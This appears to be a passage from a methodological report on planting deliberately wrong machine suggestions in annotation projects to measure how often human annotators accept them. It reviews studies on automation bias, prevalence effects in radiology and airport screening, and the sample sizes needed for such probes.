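| The model's own errors | Highest | High, because finding them takes many gold labels | Low |
| Gold labels altered by rule | Depends on the rule | Low | High |
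| Labels that unaided annotators confuse | Good for human mistakes, uncertain for machine ones | Moderate, and partly free if an unaided group is planned anyway | Moderate |
| Errors written by a language model | Good on the surface | Low to write, moderate to screen | Moderate |

A model makes some errors that no organiser would think of. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), people with domain expertise labelled clinical notes that a program had already marked up. For a patient with a persistent cough, the program suggested the label "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, and 10 users accepted it. When the program marked the right words but gave them the wrong label, the median user accepted the label 17% of the time, and some users did so far more often than others.

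Finding enough wrong suggestions is difficult. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a lung pathology program in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. At that rate, an organiser would need gold labels for about 4,400 items to collect 100 errors.

Rules are a quicker way to produce wrong suggestions. They can move a score by three points, swap two digits or replace a label with its neighbour, and they can make the errors larger in steps. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers, injecting errors that ran from subtle to blatant. The reviewers were AI systems, not people. They caught severe errors more often than subtle ones for most kinds of error, and the strongest systems found only 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. Planting errors at several severities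 would show where annotators start to miss them, which a single acceptance rate can't. However, rules may produce mistakes that the real model would never make. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and acknowledges that nobody knows how they compare with the errors in real papers.

Unaided annotators' mistakes can serve as tempting wrong suggestions. Some of these apparent mistakes turn out to be right, which is another reason for the expert check. The organiser should use one group to choose the wrong label and a new group to measure its unaided rate *U*, because the most popular wrong label in a small group may owe its lead to chance. Suppose an item has five possible wrong labels, and 4% of people would choose each of them. If 20 people label the item, the most popular wrong label will usually get at least two votes, or 10%.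 An organiser who takes *U* from the same 20 people will then subtract at least 10 points instead of 4 and underestimate excess acceptance.

Language models are most useful when the suggestion is a piece of text, such as a summary or a reason for a score, because simple rules produce clumsy sentences. A model asked for a plausible wrong answer will sometimes write a right one, or one that is wrong for a reason no annotator could see. Annotators can also recognize the wrong suggestions by their style if they are longer or tidier than the ordinary ones. Using the project's own model, with the same format and length limit, reduces this risk.

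A sensible set would probably start with the model's own errors and add rule-based ones for the types that are too rare. The organisers should record the type of every error so they can later weight the types by how often the model makes them.

Omissions are easy to forget when writing wrong suggestions. In Litvak's test, the AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper. When annotators highlight passages, the equivalent error is a passage the machine fails to mark. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions* found that users who started from the program's markings created fewer additional ones themselves, but thought in the exit survey that they had created more. Omissions can also take longer to correct. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), deleting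 a superfluous marking took much less time than adding a missing one or changing an existing one. A test that plants only superfluous markings therefore asks for the quickest kind of correction and is likely to make annotators look less anchored than they are.

### The emissions experiment

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues created wrong suggestions using rules based on mistakes they had seen a language model make. Companies report greenhouse gas emissions in three "scopes", covering their own operations (Scope 1), the electricity they buy (Scope 2) and the rest of their value chain (Scope 3). Each emissions table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" In that table, 533 was the correct figure for 2020 and the figure for 2019 was 869, so a wrong-year error would have given 869, and a typing error might have given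 553. The other kinds of error were a value from the wrong scope and a value that broke one of the definition rules at the bottom of the screen, which required, for instance, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

All the workers came from the crowdwork platform Prolific, lived in the United States and saw the same ten tables. Three particular tables always came first. The other seven followed in random order, three with right values and four with wrong ones, and only these seven counted towards the results. The researchers varied three things at random, with two versions of each, which made eight groups:

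- The suggestions on the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who rejected a value either had to type in the right one or could simply move on.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Workers caught mistyped values 82% of the time, values with the wrong year or scope about 77%, and values that broke a definition rule 31%. Only four values in the seven tables that counted were wrong, so each rate must come from one or very few tables.

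Three wrong suggestions at the start made no difference to how workers treated the later ones. The workers may have arrived with a settled opinion of AI or judged each table afresh, or many of them may not have noticed the early errors. The bonus also made no difference, but it was small and only one in ten workers would get it.

Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer values, so they let more wrong ones through and wrongly changed fewer right ones. The paper's results on accuracy don't quite match. In the descriptive results, accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). The regression, which adjusts for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time on the task, shows no change. The abstract of the 2025 version includes neither result and reports only that the extra step reduced engagement and led workers to accept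 more wrong suggestions, which makes the step sound purely harmful. The revised abstract, which Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, no longer mentions engagement and still makes no claim about accuracy in this condition.

These statements can all be true of the same data, because the gain on right values roughly offsets the loss on wrong ones. The balance depends on the mix of right and wrong values. Suppose the extra step raises undercorrection by 3 points and lowers overcorrection by 4. With four wrong values and three right ones, the changes cancel. In a project whose model is right on 92% of items, the same changes would produce about 3.4 fewer wrong verdicts per 100 items (0.92 × 4 − 0.08 × 3), even though annotators would accept more of the seeded errors.

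The same caution applies to what the researchers call the strongest predictor of performance, the workers' attitude to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the final 2,784 workers had answered a six-question survey about AI. The more sceptical half of these were more accurate overall, because they missed fewer errors. But between four and seven of the ten suggestions were wrong, which favoured suspicious workers. Where nearly all suggestions are right, the good values that sceptics reject could easily outnumber the extra errors they catch. The attitudes weren't randomly assigned either, so sceptics may differ from the others in ways the survey didn't measure. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI.

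### Persuasive errors and hard items

The 31% catch rate doesn't show that errors of definition anchor people more strongly than typing errors, because the experiment had no unaided group, as the researchers acknowledge. Many of the 69% who accepted the rule-breaking value may not have understood the table, as happened with one from the company BlackBerry. Its suggested value was right, but seeing this required knowing that companies can count the emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, by the average of the local grid or by the contracts they have signed. Only 21% of workers accepted the value, so most weren't deferring to the machine but had misunderstood the table.

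The following table keeps the acceptance rates from the experiment and adds invented rates for an unaided group.

| Error | Accepted when suggested | Same wrong value given unaided (invented) | Excess acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 18% | 0% | 18 points |
| Value that breaks a definition rule | 69% | 60% | 9 points |

Hardly anyone would type 553 by accident when the table shows 533, so the suggestion caused nearly every acceptance of a mistyped number. But people might well choose the rule-breaking value without a suggestion. On these figures, the suggestion did more harm with the error that workers caught most often.

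The lung pathology trial provides real numbers of this kind because the pathologists also made each diagnosis without the program. In 93 of the 120 observations with a wrong prediction, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the prediction, an acceptance rate of 78%. But 81 of those 93 diagnoses had already been wrong without the program, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. The other 27 diagnoses did not match the wrong prediction. Even if all 27 had been right unaided, the pathologists would have had only 39 right diagnoses to begin with, so at least 31% of their right diagnoses became wrong.

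To compare error types, an organiser can put different errors on the same item. For example, workers reading the same table could be randomly shown either 869 or 553 as the Scope 3 figure for 2020. A difference between the two errors' catch rates then can't come from a difference between tables, but the organiser still needs to measure how often unaided workers give each wrong value.

Zhu and colleagues handle difficulty by first having readers judge each answer without any supporting reasons. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers readers recognised, right answers they doubted, wrong answers they caught and wrong answers they missed. The final measure is the average accuracy across the four groups once readers also see the reasons. Each group counts equally, so a reader who accepts everything scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time. A seeded test can similarly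 include known numbers of errors that unaided judges find easy and errors that they find hard.

### Explanations attached to wrong advice

Many programs now show a reason with each suggestion. If the ordinary suggestions carry reasons, the seeded errors need them too, or annotators will recognise the errors by their missing reasons. The organisers then have to write an argument for something false, and how good that argument is may matter as much as the error itself.

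Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a program's answer and the sources it cited. The physicians also rated whether each source supported the program's answer. Overall, the program raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the program's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they found no source supporting the program's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported it.

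This is a large gap, but the physicians rated the sources themselves, and nobody assigned supportive sources at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been more likely to rate a source as supportive, and the questions with supportive-looking sources may have been harder. A seeded test could settle this by attaching a convincing source to the same wrong answer for a random half of the annotators.

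Experiments that compared advice with and without explanations give mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overruled wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on correct ones, and sometimes more, so accuracy didn't improve. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants chose the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion with a written explanation. Among those with no AI experience, 73.3% switched to the wrong answer, and no other kind of explanation misled them as often.

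The clearest evidence on the other side comes from a study using questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's answer recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation written by a language model did so 47.5% of the time. The second group also agreed with the AI more often when it was right, 89.2% of the time against 62.5%. These percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, so they would have done better by always copying it. Those who also saw explanations got 72.5% right.

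An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation against the text and see where it fails. A cited medical source may look like independent confirmation, and checking it takes expertise and time. This could explain the difference between the two studies, but the tasks also differ in many other ways, and no experiment here has varied how checkable an explanation is while holding the rest of the task constant.

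In the mathematics study by Zhu and colleagues, the model's reasoning made little difference to the students, who judged 127 of 152 answers correctly without it and 123 with it. The study also used language models as judges. Reading a small model's reasoning led them to catch 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers they had first accepted, but 60% after developers had trained that model on people's preferences between answers. Errors written by an older or simpler model may therefore be easier to catch than those annotators will meet in the current model's output, so a set of seeded errors probably needs replacing when the project changes its model.

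Organisers can measure how much the reasons matter in their own project by showing some annotators a wrong suggestion with its reason and others the same suggestion without it. The expert screening should cover the reason too, since a false argument can include claims that nobody can check from the screen.

### Tasks without one right answer

Many annotation tasks require a judgement, such as which of two chatbot answers is better or whether a speaker sounds hopeful. In these tasks, an organiser can't plant a suggestion that is simply wrong.

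The simplest way around this is to choose pairs in which one answer is clearly worse, perhaps because it contradicts itself or answers a different question, and suggest that one as the better. The difference has to be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their preference judgements after three days and chose the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" reversed so often that the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test models. A wrong suggestion on a close pair would mostly measure this inconsistency.

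The drawback of absurd suggestions is that annotators who reject them may still follow the machine on every close call. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports a similar test. In the study, 410 online workers made more than 7,000 annotations, most of them on the themes of quotes from group conversations in New York City about Covid-19 vaccination. Each worker also got two test questions with obvious answers. Workers failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between those who saw a language model's suggestions and those who didn't.

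The suggestions changed the labels substantially. Without them, a majority of workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4, the study's main model, assigned to the quotes. When workers saw its suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing the decision to vaccinate on data, rose from 4 to 19, so a health department reading the results would have got a different picture of why people were vaccinated.

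Showing workers the suggestions also raised the model's measured performance. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama, a second model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. These gains are far larger than the few points that Berzak and colleagues found for parsers, perhaps because themes leave more room for interpretation than grammar does.

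It is hard to say whether the labels got worse. The two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided workers, so the models may have applied the themes differently from the workers, and a reader could argue for either set of labels.

Giving raters opposite suggestions measures anchoring without requiring anyone to know which answer is better. For each pair of chatbot answers, a coin toss decides whether a rater sees A or B marked as the model's choice. Both groups read the same two answers, so if the suggestion had no influence, about the same share of each group would prefer A. If 70% prefer A when A is marked and 45% prefer A when B is marked, the suggestion has an effect of 25 points.

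If an unaided group also rates the pair and 60% of it prefers A, the gap splits into two parts. Recommending A added 10 points to A's share, and recommending B took away 15, which is the same as adding 15 to B's share. Each part is the excess acceptance of one suggestion, and as long as raters have to choose one of the answers, the gap is always the sum of the two:

(70 − 60) + (55 − 40) = 25.

When raters give scores, the organisers can measure the pull of the suggestions by dividing the difference in average scores by the difference in suggested scores. If half of the raters see a suggested score of 8 and give 6.6 on average, while the others see a 4 and give 5.4, the pull is 1.2 ÷ 4, or 0.3. This is on the same scale as the weight of advice, but raters don't have to give an answer before they see the suggestion.

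Comparing two random groups also avoids a problem with two-round designs, in which raters may change their minds by chance on the second look, because these changes average out across a group. Averages can be stable even when individual ratings vary. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and found almost the same preferences in both, with a reliability of about 0.97.

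Close pairs will usually show a bigger gap than lopsided ones, so a project should report the gap for each kind and use pairs like the ones it normally collects. It should also keep the test labels out of the finished data, even averaged across the two groups. In the example, the average share choosing A is 57.5%, below the unaided share of 60%, because the two suggestions shifted annotators by different amounts.

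Opposite suggestions suit questions of tone or helpfulness better than political ones. *Biased AI Autocomplete Shifts People's Opinions, and Warnings Do Not Help* (2026) describes experiments at Cornell University, with 2,500 participants in total, in which one-sided writing suggestions shifted political opinions. Telling people about the bias afterwards didn't undo the shift, so organisers can't rely on an explanation at the end of the test.

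## Setting the error rate, the order and the number of probes

Planting errors makes the machine look worse than it is. The invented company's model is wrong on 8,000 of 100,000 items, and the company adds 5,000 seeded errors. The seeding rate is the share of all items that carry a seeded error, here 5,000 ÷ 105,000, or 4.8%. The experienced error rate is the share of all suggestions that are wrong, counting the model's own mistakes as well as the planted ones:

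(8,000 + 5,000) ÷ 105,000 = 12.4%.

If a fraction *s* of the suggestions are deliberately wrong and the model is wrong at rate *m* on the rest, annotators experience an error rate of *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*. With a model that is wrong 8% of the time, the rate without the test would be 8%.

People probably check more carefully when they find mistakes more often. If so, the seeded errors lower the acceptance rate they are meant to measure. The measured rate would still apply to the model's own errors in the same batch, because annotators saw them under the same conditions. But a company that ran the test once and then stopped seeding errors would underestimate how many of the model's errors annotators accept afterwards.

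Annotators can only react to the errors they notice. If they accept 35% of wrong suggestions, whether the errors are the machine's own or planted for the test, they notice errors in 5.2% of suggestions without the test and 8% with it. Planting mistyped digits, which nearly everyone spots, would raise the second figure more than planting errors that break a definition rule.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

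People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare than when it is common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of items that contain the target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. An annotator checking suggestions is also searching, and the wrong suggestions are the targets.

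Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working breast-screening clinic, using a method close to seeding. Cancer is rare in such clinics, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cases for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Over nine months, the researchers mixed 100 old sets of mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Fifty showed a cancer that a biopsy had confirmed at the time or later, and fifty came from women who had stayed healthy for at least two more years. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but the cases carried fictitious names, and nobody reported recognising one as out of place. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only when trying to file an abnormal report. The added cases raised the share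 with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours. This time half of the cases had cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| In the single sitting, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

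All six radiologists found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other 8. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, the radiologists had a higher threshold for reporting a cancer in the clinic and a lower sensitivity (*d′*), about 1.4 against 1.8.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them. That seems reasonable, though people who know they are being tested may also concentrate more than usual. The clinic figure is also imprecise, because each cancer was read only once there. With 15 misses out of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Still, an organiser who tests annotators in a special session where half of the suggestions are wrong should expect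 them to perform better there than in daily work.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tried to make use of the effect by adding fake targets. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, searched noisy images for a faint letter T or, in a second experiment, a fuzzy disc that stood for a tumour. Only 4% of the images had a target. In one arrangement, two people looked at every image and a third settled disagreements, as in the screening service in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one person looked at each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence to 44%. The participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

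With the extra images, people searching for the letter took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. They seem to have searched more thoroughly, and they probably found more of the targets. When the targets were fuzzy discs, which were easier to confuse with the background, the extra images also led people to find more of them, but people spent no longer on empty images. Their false alarm rate nearly tripled to about 20%, and *d′* stayed about the same. They had become more willing to say yes without getting better at telling a target from noise, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

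The same could happen to annotators. A high seeding rate may lead them to reject more suggestions of every kind, so that they accept fewer wrong suggestions but also replace more correct labels with wrong ones. Measuring overcorrection at the same seeding rate would show whether this is happening.

The kind of error matters too. Chen and Howe describe earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which a frequently shown tool helped people find a different, rare tool. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting many mistyped digits might therefore make annotators more alert to typing errors but no better at noticing values that break a definition rule. The acceptance rate would fall, but the model's subtler errors would get through as often as before.

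### Complacency when a machine's reliability is steady

Research on aircraft automation studied people supervising a machine, which is closer to the annotator's position. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

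After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When watching the system was their only task, people noticed its failures very efficiently, and varying its reliability made no difference.

A model that is wrong on 8% of items every day resembles the steady system. Clustering the seeded errors would make its reliability seem to vary, which might make annotators more alert than they would be in ordinary work. The experiment also suggests that surroundings affect alertness. An annotator who answers messages between items may not stay alert as long as one with nothing else to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for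 the result.

It is harder to say how strongly people respond to a given change in the error rate. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five went wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. So people took the errors into account, but their bids fell by only 6 cents where the value fell by 20. (They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected a different success rate.)

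These participants also saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, which annotators seldom get. On this evidence, raising the share of wrong suggestions from 8% to 12% may change annotators' behaviour only a little. But none of these experiments varied the seeding rate in an annotation project, so an organiser has to measure the effect or avoid it.

### A text study with two error rates

Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder (2009), in *Assessing the benefits of partial automatic pre-labeling for frame-semantic annotation*, planted errors in suggested text annotations long before language models wrote such suggestions. They used FrameNet, a database that groups word meanings by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame. The verb "collaborate", for example, belongs to a frame with partners and a joint undertaking. Annotators had to choose the right frame for the verb *rush*, *look*,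 *follow*, *throw*, *feel* or *scream* in each of 360 sentences.

The researchers split the sentences into three batches. Each annotator labelled one batch with no suggestions, one with suggestions from a program called Shalmaneser, and one where the suggestions were gold labels to which the researchers had added errors by hand. Three of the six annotators were the researchers themselves, and the other three were students with at least a year's experience of this work. All six had practised on 240 other sentences the week before.

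The table gives average F-scores (100 is perfect), calculated from the scores that the paper lists for each batch and annotator.

| Suggestions shown | Score of the suggestions alone | Score after the annotators' work |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4 |
| Shalmaneser | 66.7 | 89.1 |
| Gold labels with planted errors | 91.0 | 92.2 |

Every annotator did better with the planted-error suggestions than with none. Four of the six also did better with Shalmaneser's suggestions than with none, but that difference was not statistically significant. The annotators tended to make the same types of mistake in all three conditions, and these differed from Shalmaneser's mistakes. Rehbein and colleagues concluded that even poor suggestions do "not corrupt human annotators on a grand scale".

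The Shalmaneser result supports this. Almost three in ten of the program's suggested frames were wrong, so an annotator who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 67. The actual annotators scored 89, which means they overruled most of the errors. In an earlier pilot, annotators had often ignored the suggestions altogether.

We can learn much less from the planted errors. An annotator who accepted every suggestion in that condition would have scored 91.0, well above the 87.4 that people scored unaided, so the improvement could have come from copying. The researchers measured F-scores but didn't count how many planted errors each person left in place. There were only about 30 planted errors, and each annotator saw between 8 and 14.

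An experiment with six annotators can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Suppose the program's wrong suggestions raised the rate of wrong answers on those items by 10 percentage points. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the overall score would fall by about 3 points, and the six annotators' unaided scores already ranged from 82 to 90. The correct suggestions could also hide this drop by improving answers on other items. Three of the six annotators knew that the experiment contained planted errors, because they had designed it.

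The two kinds of suggestion differed in both their error rate and the source of their errors, so an organiser who compared the model's real errors at 30% with invented ones at 9% couldn't tell which difference had mattered. Showing both kinds of error at the same overall rate would isolate the effect of their source.

### Keeping the error rate where it was

An organiser who has gold labels can plant errors without raising the error rate at all, by giving most of the gold items correct suggestions. The invented company has 5,000 gold items. If 400 of them get a wrong suggestion and 4,600 a right one, the experienced error rate is

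(8,000 + 400) ÷ 105,000 = 8%,

exactly what it would be without the test. Annotators do the same amount of work as in the original plan, and the company also gets an overcorrection rate from the 4,600 correct suggestions. It only has 400 different probes instead of 5,000, which is often enough, as the calculations below show.

This works when the organisers know roughly how often the model is wrong. If they don't, they can estimate this by labelling a random sample of its output from scratch. They also need to check the share of wrong suggestions each annotator gets, since the average could be 8% while some people see 2% and others 20%.

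A study can also vary the seeding rate on purpose. Suppose a random half of the annotators work with a seeding rate of 1% and accept 42% of the seeded errors, while the rest work at 5% and accept 35%. The seeding is then changing the behaviour it is meant to measure. Extending a straight line through the two results to a seeding rate of zero gives about 44%, an estimate of how often annotators accept wrong suggestions when no test is running. This estimate is rough, because the true relationship may not be a straight line and both figures carry sampling error.

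### Where the errors go

Starting with a run of correct suggestions gives annotators a reason to trust the machine, and a later error then shows how that trust affects their answers. Dratsch and colleagues began their mammography experiment with ten cases in which the suggestions were correct. Starting with errors may instead make annotators suspicious for the rest of the session.

Several researchers have found that first impressions affect how far people rely on a system. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) mentions an earlier experiment by the same team in which good and bad first impressions had this effect. In another study, from 2021, Nourani and colleagues found that people relied on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) advises designers who want to show users both the strengths and the weaknesses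 of an AI system to avoid a bad first impression, because it may lead users to rely on the system too little. Yet in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, three wrong suggestions at the start made no difference to how workers treated the next seven.

Four of those seven were also wrong, so workers in both groups soon had plenty of errors to notice. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. The whole task therefore took about nine minutes, whereas complacency in the flight simulator took about 20 minutes to appear. This makes the experiment weak evidence of how a week of good suggestions affects an annotator.

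The effect of order can also be confused with that of practice. Two of Rehbein's annotators saw the planted-error suggestions first, then Shalmaneser's, then none, and they were the only two who did worse with Shalmaneser than with no suggestions. Rehbein and colleagues favour the explanation that these two had the most practice by the time they reached the unaided batch. The good suggestions may instead have made them too trusting, but two other annotators, who started with no suggestions, also went straight from the planted-error batch to Shalmaneser's and did better with Shalmaneser than unaided. For future studies, the researchers proposed cutting the data into smaller pieces, so that every condition comes up at several stages of the work.

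For an ordinary project, random positions are the safest choice, with a different order for each annotator. If every twentieth suggestion is wrong, somebody will eventually notice. But random placement can produce clusters. If an organiser scatters ten probes at random among 200 items, the chance that at least two are adjacent is about 38%. Dividing the items into ten blocks of 20 and placing one probe at random in each nearly always prevents this.

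A few obviously wrong suggestions close together could make annotators more careful with whatever follows, including the next probe. Chen and Howe describe experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 images, only 2% of which had a target. Among these the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets, and gave feedback during the bursts. Participants then missed no more targets in the low-prevalence stretches than in the bursts, though they also raised more false alarms. The effect of a burst fades over a few dozen images.

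A short warm-up without probes lets annotators get used to the task. In a real project, a 30-item warm-up will still contain about two or three of the model's own errors if the model is wrong 8% of the time, so organisers who want an error-free warm-up have to use gold items. Organisers should also record the position of every probe, because an overall average would not show, for example, that annotators accepted 28% of the seeded errors in their first hour and 41% in their third.

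### How many probes a group needs

The number of probes depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an acceptance rate *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, the number of independent judgements needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

For a rate of 35% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the number of probes needed is 3.84 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.0025, or about 350. An organiser who can't guess the rate in advance can use 50%, which gives the largest number, about 385.

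Ten judgements from one person aren't independent, because someone who accepts one wrong suggestion is more likely to accept the next. The intraclass correlation, written *ρ*, measures how much alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if annotators don't differ in how readily they accept errors, and 1 if each of them either always accepts or always refuses. With *m* probes per person, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

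design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

If *ρ* is 0.1 and each person gets ten probes, the factor is 1.9, so the organiser needs 350 × 1.9 = 665 judgements, from 67 people. Giving each person more probes slowly reduces the number of people needed but quickly increases the number of judgements.

| Probes per annotator | Judgements needed | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 10 | 665 | 67 |
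| 20 | 1,015 | 51 |
| 50 | 2,065 | 42 |

An organiser who wants to know how annotators of this kind behave, including future hires, needs at least about 35 annotators to get a margin of 5 points, however many probes each one sees. A company that only wants to know about its present staff, and tests all of them equally, needs about 315 judgements for the same margin, because it isn't generalising to untested people.

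*ρ* is usually a guess before the test. Beck and colleagues planned the emissions experiment with a design effect of 1.25, based on earlier data from the same kind of table. If that figure refers to ten judgements per person, *ρ* was only about 0.03. A pilot will give a rough value for the project.

Estimating excess acceptance takes more judgements than estimating the acceptance rate alone, because the unaided group's rate is uncertain too. If the rates are 35% in the aided group and 12% in the unaided group, estimating the 23-point difference to within 5 points takes about 510 independent judgements in each group. With ten judgements per person and *ρ* at 0.1, each group needs 98 people.

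These numbers apply when there are many different seeded errors. If all 67 people see the same ten, you get a very precise estimate for those ten errors but learn little about any others. Some kinds of error are so much easier to catch than others that the choice of errors can easily affect the result more than the choice of people. It's better to write a hundred or more errors and show each to a few annotators.

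### Judging one annotator, and what airports have learned

Ten probes each are far too few to show which annotators are careless. If an annotator accepts 3 of 10 seeded errors, the 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 11% to 60%, so she could be one of the best people on the project or one of the worst. If she accepted 30 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%. Even if all 67 annotators had exactly the same true rate of 35%, about six of them would accept six or more of their ten probes by chance, and about six others would accept one or none.

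Airports have long dealt with this problem, and many use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. The officer gets immediate feedback, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold. The systems usually add false threats to between 1% and 4% of cabin bags. They are also meant to counter the prevalence effect, since real bombs are extremely rare. Because the system runs all the time, the seeding rate is the same in testing and in normal work.

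In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million projected threats and 728 officers. The seeding rate was 2.9%. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences and not luck. Textbooks recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication, and 0.8 or ideally 0.9 when the score has consequences for the person.

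| Reliability | Projected threats needed per officer, average over the four years | Range across half-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 to 728 |

Officers saw an average of 345 projected threats in half a year and rarely saw enough to meet the strictest standard. In the last half-year, no officer saw the 728 needed to meet it.

As the officers' average detection rate approached 90%, they differed less from one another, so it took more probes to tell them apart. Some may have improved, and some may have got to know the images, which the airport replaced at a rate of about 10% a year. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had already found that easy probes give poor measurements. They compared officers' scores on odd and even days. With an easy set of images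 and 333 officers, the correlation was 0.33 after seven months. With harder images and 74 officers, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The system with harder images also showed whole prepared bags instead of projecting a threat into a random spot, which probably helped. So a few hundred seeded errors that nearly everyone catches can be less useful for comparing annotators than a few dozen harder ones.

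The intraclass correlation links this to the calculation for groups. The reliability of a score from *n* probes is

reliability = *n* × *ρ* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.1, ten probes give a reliability of 0.53, and reaching 0.9 takes 81 probes. In the airport's best half-year, 93 probes gave a reliability of 0.7, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.024. At that value, ten probes give a reliability of only 0.2. When annotators differ a lot, it takes more annotators to estimate the average but fewer probes per annotator to tell them apart.

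Reliable scores must also predict how well officers detect real threats. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer whose detection rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test. But officers caught 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected threats, some of which look artificial. The scores therefore ranked officers fairly well but overstated their detection rates. Similarly, seeded errors that stand out from the model's own would lead a project manager to overestimate how many of the model's errors annotators catch.

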